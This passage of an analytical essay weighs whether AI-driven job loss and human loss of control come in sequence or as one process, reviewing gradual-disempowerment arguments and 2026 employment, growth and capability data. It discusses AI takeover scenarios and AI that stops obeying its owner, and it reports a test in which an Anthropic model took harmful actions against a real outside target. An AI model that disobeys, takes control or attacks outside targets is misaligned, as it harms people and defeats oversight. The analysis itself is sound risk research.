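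### The economy, culture and the state

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, contains an earlier version of this concern, which does not depend on a hostile AI. It lists the economic displacement of people among the social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. Krueger also co-wrote the fullest account of how it might happen.

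Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do their work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

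Labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Firms make coffee because people want it and earn the money to pay for it. A firm that keeps people in charge of investment and purchasing will lose to rivals whose AI decides faster. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for workers, but have few such duties towards AI. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession stop training for it, which makes the machines more necessary. Wages then dwindle, and more of the economy serves machines and firms instead of people.

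Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to pay for necessities even though the economy is booming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the second outcome as a flowchart that starts with capable AI and leads to its wide use, then to job losses, and finally to people who cannot afford to survive.

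Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas spread between people, so an idea that ruins the people who hold it eventually loses its believers. But AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas without human believers, and can test thousands of versions to find which hold people's attention. Kulveit and colleagues mention Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and unrelated models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the example shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly through machines.

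Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to bring about mass schooling and wider voting rights. Even dictators have had to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue tend to listen to their people less. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to police the streets would need its citizens for very little.

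Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems for protection from the others would only shift the problem from one system to another. If the government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would lose their economic power over the state and become dependent on it. Companies that profit from AI would also use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Hammond worries that the economic shock will wear institutions out before superintelligence arrives, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions can keep running smoothly and stop serving people even without superintelligence.

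*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, until together they pass a critical threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that her accumulative scenario still relies a good deal on attackers such as hackers. They worry more about harms from the ordinary workings of capitalism, and doubt that these would threaten humanity's existence.

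The weakest part of these accounts is the assumption that AI keeps improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both make this assumption. Chip factories and data centres need electricity, investors and a functioning state, and mass unemployment could bring riots, bans or a financial crisis that cuts off all three. Early job losses might then interrupt the process they were supposed to start. The interruption could be short, though, particularly if rival countries kept developing AI.

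### A country that lives on its shares

One objection to treating job loss and loss of control as a single process is that we can imagine the first without the second. AI could do all the work in a country whose citizens own the companies, live well on the dividends and still have the vote.

Neither retired people nor Norway shows what would happen to a country that needed nobody's work, even if its people kept their property and their government. Retired people already live somewhat like the people of such a country, and politicians court them eagerly, but they depend on younger people who work. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and most of its adults still work and pay tax.

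People could also lose ownership of wealth gradually. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. In a made-up example, such systems start with 1 percent of a country's wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while people start with the other 99 percent and spend half of their earnings.

| Return on wealth | Growth of people's wealth | Growth of AI-owned wealth | Time until AI owns half |
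|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 2.5% a year | 5% a year | About 190 years |
| 30% a year | 15% a year | 30% a year | About 37 years |

At the higher rate of return, people would be well over 100 times as rich by the time they lost their majority. This is the most comfortable form of relative disempowerment, so voters might not object to it.

If citizens did object, they could stop it by forbidding AI to own property or by taxing it. The country's safety therefore depends on the vote, which citizens would be less able to enforce than they are now, because they could not strike and the police might be machines. Only the law, and AI that obeyed the law, could stop a government that decided to ignore an election. Citizens with capable AI advisers of their own would be in a better position, and Kulveit and colleagues probably give too little weight to this. But the advisers would have to be loyal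 to the citizens and about as good as the government's.

This country has lost its jobs but kept control, at least for a generation or two, so one loss can happen without the other. It is less clear that the arrangement would last. Owning shares outright would protect people better than an annual government payment, which a minister could cut in the next budget.

### One owner of all the AI

If one person controlled every AI in the world and the AIs obeyed, everyone else would lose both work and power, as Grace would predict, and would depend on the owner's generosity to eat. For nearly everyone, this may be as bad as losing control to a machine. But a human would still be in charge, and humanity would survive if that person wanted it to.

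The case also removes the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. Firms and governments hand decisions to AI because rivals who do so would otherwise beat them, but an owner without rivals can go slowly and keep the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that AI would do so much work, so fast, that nobody could oversee it properly. The owner might give orders for years without knowing how well anyone was carrying them out.

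If the AI then stopped obeying, the owner would lose control too, perhaps suddenly. That would be a separate event, long after the last job had gone. Total unemployment followed by a takeover is close to the original two-stage account, although the AI that took the jobs would be far more capable than the AI in most versions of that account.

Grace and Kulveit et al. describe a possible future in which many competing owners hand over more and more to AI and no later takeover is necessary. Lost jobs would probably still be the first sign, because they are easier to count than lost influence, and how people handled them would matter even more than in Hammond's version. But there would be no interval between the stages. A government that dealt with unemployment first and left control for later might already have made the important decisions about control, for example by replacing its police with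 AI or making everyone dependent on a benefit.

In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone considers what this would mean for policy. She accepts that the danger depends on the debatable assumptions that AI will do most cognitive tasks better than people, that it will take over most paid work, and that people will fail to keep high-level control of it. If they hold, a basic income solves only half the problem, because it gives people money but not power. She suggests asking which jobs, perhaps in politics and infrastructure, should stay human for the sake of humanity as a whole, even if the people who do them could easily find other work. Ordinary employment policy would not identify those jobs, because it is based on which workers need jobs.

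## What jobs, growth and AI capabilities show about the order so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on how language models affect an economy. The main accounts of AI risk lead to somewhat different expectations for late 2026.

| Account | Jobs | Growth | AI abilities and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption first | Clear losses in exposed occupations, starting to spread | Ordinary or faster | Useful for much paid work, unable to take control |
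| Danger first | Few losses outside programming | Ordinary | Fast gains in research, hacking or persuasion, and some serious incidents |
| Slow spread | Losses in a few occupations, little change overall | Ordinary | Abilities well ahead of use, and failures that engineers can learn from |
| One process | Workers losing jobs and bargaining power together | Ordinary or faster, with more going to owners of capital | People leaving more and more decisions to AI |

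Most of these are inferences, because few of the people who hold these views said what they expected by 2026. *AI 2027* is an exception, as it describes turmoil among junior software engineers and a march of 10,000 people in Washington. All four accounts are also consistent with ordinary growth and some job losses in 2026, so only fairly large effects would distinguish them.

### Unemployment and layoffs

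American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell by a tenth of a point that month only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The economy lost 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected it to add about 90,000. Carl Weinberg, of the research firm High Frequency Economics, still called the jobs report "awesomely strong". He thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one, so firms can't find more people to hire. But the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year, and the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have left it.

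Few people are losing their jobs. Employers laid off or discharged 1 percent of workers in October, close to a historic low (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields where AI could do a lot of the work. These openings may not lead to hires, though, and the overall hiring rate didn't change.

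Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026). The February figure was similar, at 1.7 million, according to the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026). If monthly layoffs stayed near the September level throughout the period, companies attributed roughly one in 320 to AI.

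The count could be too low or too high. It includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes, teams that shrink as people leave, and the ten school-leavers in the hypothetical town. It could be too high because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because it is adopting AI. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm collects layoff announcements, said in April that the money for those jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work. Layoffs that pay for a data centre are caused by AI, but they aren't evidence that AI could replace the people who were dismissed.

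Challenger's figures show how unstable such explanations are. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 that October, a drop of 97 percent. Most of the change must come from how companies explained their cuts, or from the timing of a few large announcements, because AI's ability to replace people did not fall that much in five months.

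Goldman also estimates AI's effect on employment with a statistical model, which should capture some of the hiring that never happens. In June it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. This is more than twice the average number of announced layoffs but tiny compared with the 5.4 million people American employers hire in a month. The losses are mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Goldman memo in October added finance, telecommunications and administrative services. The addition of finance is hard to reconcile with the jump in finance openings the same month, though one month's openings can be misleading.

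Low layoffs in a growing economy may also be a poor guide to later job losses. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that firms have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If firms do the same with AI, how long job losses lag behind AI capabilities will depend partly on when the next recession comes. Many people could then lose their jobs within a few months to AI that had been able to do their work for years.

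### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI has already affected jobs concerns people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of a study first released in 2025, uses payroll records from ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, then compares how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT appeared.

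Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample has grown by about 6 percent.

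Firms have opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. Job losses are greatest in occupations where people tend to have Claude do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

The 19 percent gap involves few jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs therefore come to about 1 percent of the total, so a gap this large can exist alongside 4 percent unemployment. The measure may also exaggerate the harm. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job instead, employment falls in the more exposed group and rises in the less exposed one, which widens the gap twice even though she has a job.

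Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have left new graduates less prepared. In a direct comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed group of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed group. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference drops to 9 points, and in another version of the sample it drops to 6, which could be due to chance. But this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. Language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so their effects should appear in occupations that employ many graduates.

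*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, since updated with data up to 2026) looks at the occupations where exposure to AI has grown most. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 9 percent on average, and the number of young workers without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15 percent. In the occupations where exposure grew least, both numbers rose slightly. A problem that affected only graduates would not produce this pattern, so the paper helps a little in narrowing down the cause.

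Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic in 2020, when people could do many of those jobs from home, so some later decline was likely anyway. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but a return to normal can't explain the other 17, which came after November 2022.

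Other economists have blamed interest rates, which started to rise in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that rates poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The occupations high rates hurt most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the 18-point estimate by only a tenth of a point.

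The gap is much smaller in national data, which is a harder problem. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell behind by 13 points in the ADP sample but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The firms in the ADP sample are mostly larger ones, and few have fewer than ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, that most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Bureau weights its survey also explain part of it.

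### Evidence from unemployment and from Denmark

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, in a March 2026 study for Anthropic, looked at unemployment instead. They measured an occupation's exposure by combining what language models could do in theory with what people use Claude for at work. They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has not changed by a detectable amount since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they would have detected a change of about one percentage point. A rise in unemployment among exposed workers like that of the 2007–2009 recession, when the American rate doubled, would have been obvious.

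Unemployment figures can miss people who have never had a job, because the survey identifies workers by their last occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. This age group entered exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. This supports the finding from the ADP data that young people are having more trouble getting into these occupations, although some may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

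Denmark allows a more direct test, because researchers there know which workers and firms use AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), compares people who adopted chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 2 percent.

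Humlum and Vestergaard also find that young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at about the same rates as other workplaces.

This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI for young workers' troubles, but it doesn't rule AI out as a cause. A firm without chatbots might stop hiring junior writers because it expects to use AI soon, or because it now buys its copy from an agency that uses AI. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss both effects. The two kinds of workplace also differ less than they seem to, since about 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used them at work. And the records stop at the end of 2024, when AI could answer questions but could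 do very few long tasks by itself.

People's work in Denmark did change. About 17 percent of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted this kind of work. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation. Those who did had earnings that grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few switched to affect the average.

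Freelancers, whom clients can simply stop hiring, felt the effects sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research it cites found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24 percent, and both changes are consistent with ordinary displacement.

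### Growth and the data centre boom

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis had first estimated 3.4 percent in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent. One good quarter is weak evidence, since growth reached 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and then fell to 0.2 percent by the end of that year. Growth over the whole year to September 2026 was probably no more than about 2.5 percent.

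Much of the recent economic strength comes from building the equipment for AI, not from using it. Business investment grew at a 12.7 percent annual rate in the third quarter, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. By Goldman's figures, annual American investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase worth 2.1 percent of GDP. Over nearly four years, that would have added roughly half a percentage point a year to growth if American factories had made all the hardware. But Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that imports made the net contribution smaller. In the first estimate, the biggest change from the previous quarter was in inventories, the goods that firms have made but not yet sold.

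Goldman estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, up from 212,000 in the estimate *Fortune* reported in June. AI may so far have created more jobs on building sites than companies say it has destroyed in offices, but the two numbers measure different things and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent annual rate as data centres crowded out home building. This is the early disruption that Epoch AI's GATE model suggested.

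Evidence that AI is making the economy more productive is harder to find. If about the same number of people were working as a year earlier, output per worker grew by no more than about 2.5 percent, which is good but far from unprecedented. Hourly wages grew by 3 percent over the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so the average worker's hourly pay bought slightly less. Fuel prices had soared, however, so this is weak evidence that the economy is starting to grow without benefiting workers. If AI were reducing pay, the effect ought to be largest where it competes most with people, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in pay trends between exposed and other occupations.

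Only 25 percent of American workplaces use AI, according to Goldman's tracker, though over 60 percent do in computing and publishing. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. Goldman also finds weaker employment growth and higher unemployment in industries that use AI more. This result is later and less reassuring than Anthropic's, but the industries compared may differ in many other ways.

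None of this comes close to meeting Christiano's test, which requires the world economy to grow about 19 percent a year for four years. Even if the United States kept growing at the rate of its best recent quarter, that would be less than a fourth of the required rate. The test doesn't favour either side so far, since Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected ordinary growth at this stage.

### How far ability has run ahead

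AI's abilities have changed much more than the economy has. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

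AI models are also good at hacking, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model took harmful actions against a real outside target, though the institute reported no resulting damage.

These abilities are not yet enough for AI to take over. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their makers' wishes. In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training that makes models behave well. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Safety that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, so METR's judgement is reassuring only about the models it covers.

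Anthropic's labour study measures how far use lags behind ability in ordinary work. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but people were using Claude in a substantial way for only 33 percent. The theoretical figure, which is a share of tasks rather than jobs, comes from ratings made in 2023 and may be too high, since speeding up a task is easier than taking it over.

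It is therefore hard to know whether AI able to disrupt the economy already exists. If it does, the small effects so far mean that the lag between capability and disruption is long. If current models are still too unreliable, as Epoch AI's tests on its own office work suggest, the lag has not begun. There are four years of evidence for a long lag if we count from ChatGPT's release, but only months if we count from the arrival of agents that can do a day's programming.

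### What the order so far supports

In 2026, AI solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, while American unemployment was 4 percent and three quarters of workplaces did not use AI. This counts strongly against the order many people have imagined, in which AI moves from routine jobs to skilled ones and finally to science. Karnofsky also doubted that order.

Mathematics is a special case, however. A computer can check a proof but not a marketing plan, so in mathematics a model can try thousands of approaches and keep only what works. An AI company may also be willing to run 10,000 agents for days to solve a famous problem, but few firms would pay for that to answer customers' emails. Success in mathematics shows that strong research ability can arrive before large economic disruption, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could outwit a government.

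Neither a large economic disruption nor a catastrophe has happened yet, so the order of the two is still undecided. Smaller harms of both kinds have appeared at around the same time. Some young workers have fewer job openings, and a few models have attacked targets outside their tests. A point of no return might also be hard to recognise. Somebody could argue from the $697 billion a year in extra hardware investment that the United States is getting close to Kokotajlo's example, weak AI that is too profitable to slow down. The employment figures would not be evidence for or against that argument.

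Low unemployment is consistent with every account in the table. It makes the most dramatic forecasts of immediate job loss less likely, but few of the authors discussed here made one for 2026. Leicht expected a mild start, as did Kapoor and Narayanan, so low unemployment gives little reason to prefer either account.

Fewer jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI could be the start of the first stage, or the losses in particular occupations that Kapoor and Narayanan expected. *AI 2027* predicted roughly the same for junior programmers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same pattern when they leave out computer occupations. It would also fit an early stage of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The payroll data can't show which of these is happening, because all of them begin with firms hiring fewer beginners.

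The gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for is more informative. It makes a long economic lag more likely, which is evidence against accounts such as Hammond's, where AI upsets institutions quickly. But a long lag supports both the view that change will be slow and manageable and the view that danger will come before disruption. These views differ on whether people can control very capable AI, which job figures don't measure. The hacking incidents are more relevant to that question, but they also fit both views. Kokotajlo would count them as warning shots, while Kapoor and Narayanan would expect engineers to learn from them. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, such failures should become rarer or less serious as models improve. If the failures grow more serious despite engineers' fixes, that would be evidence for the danger-first account, even if unemployment stayed at 4 percent.
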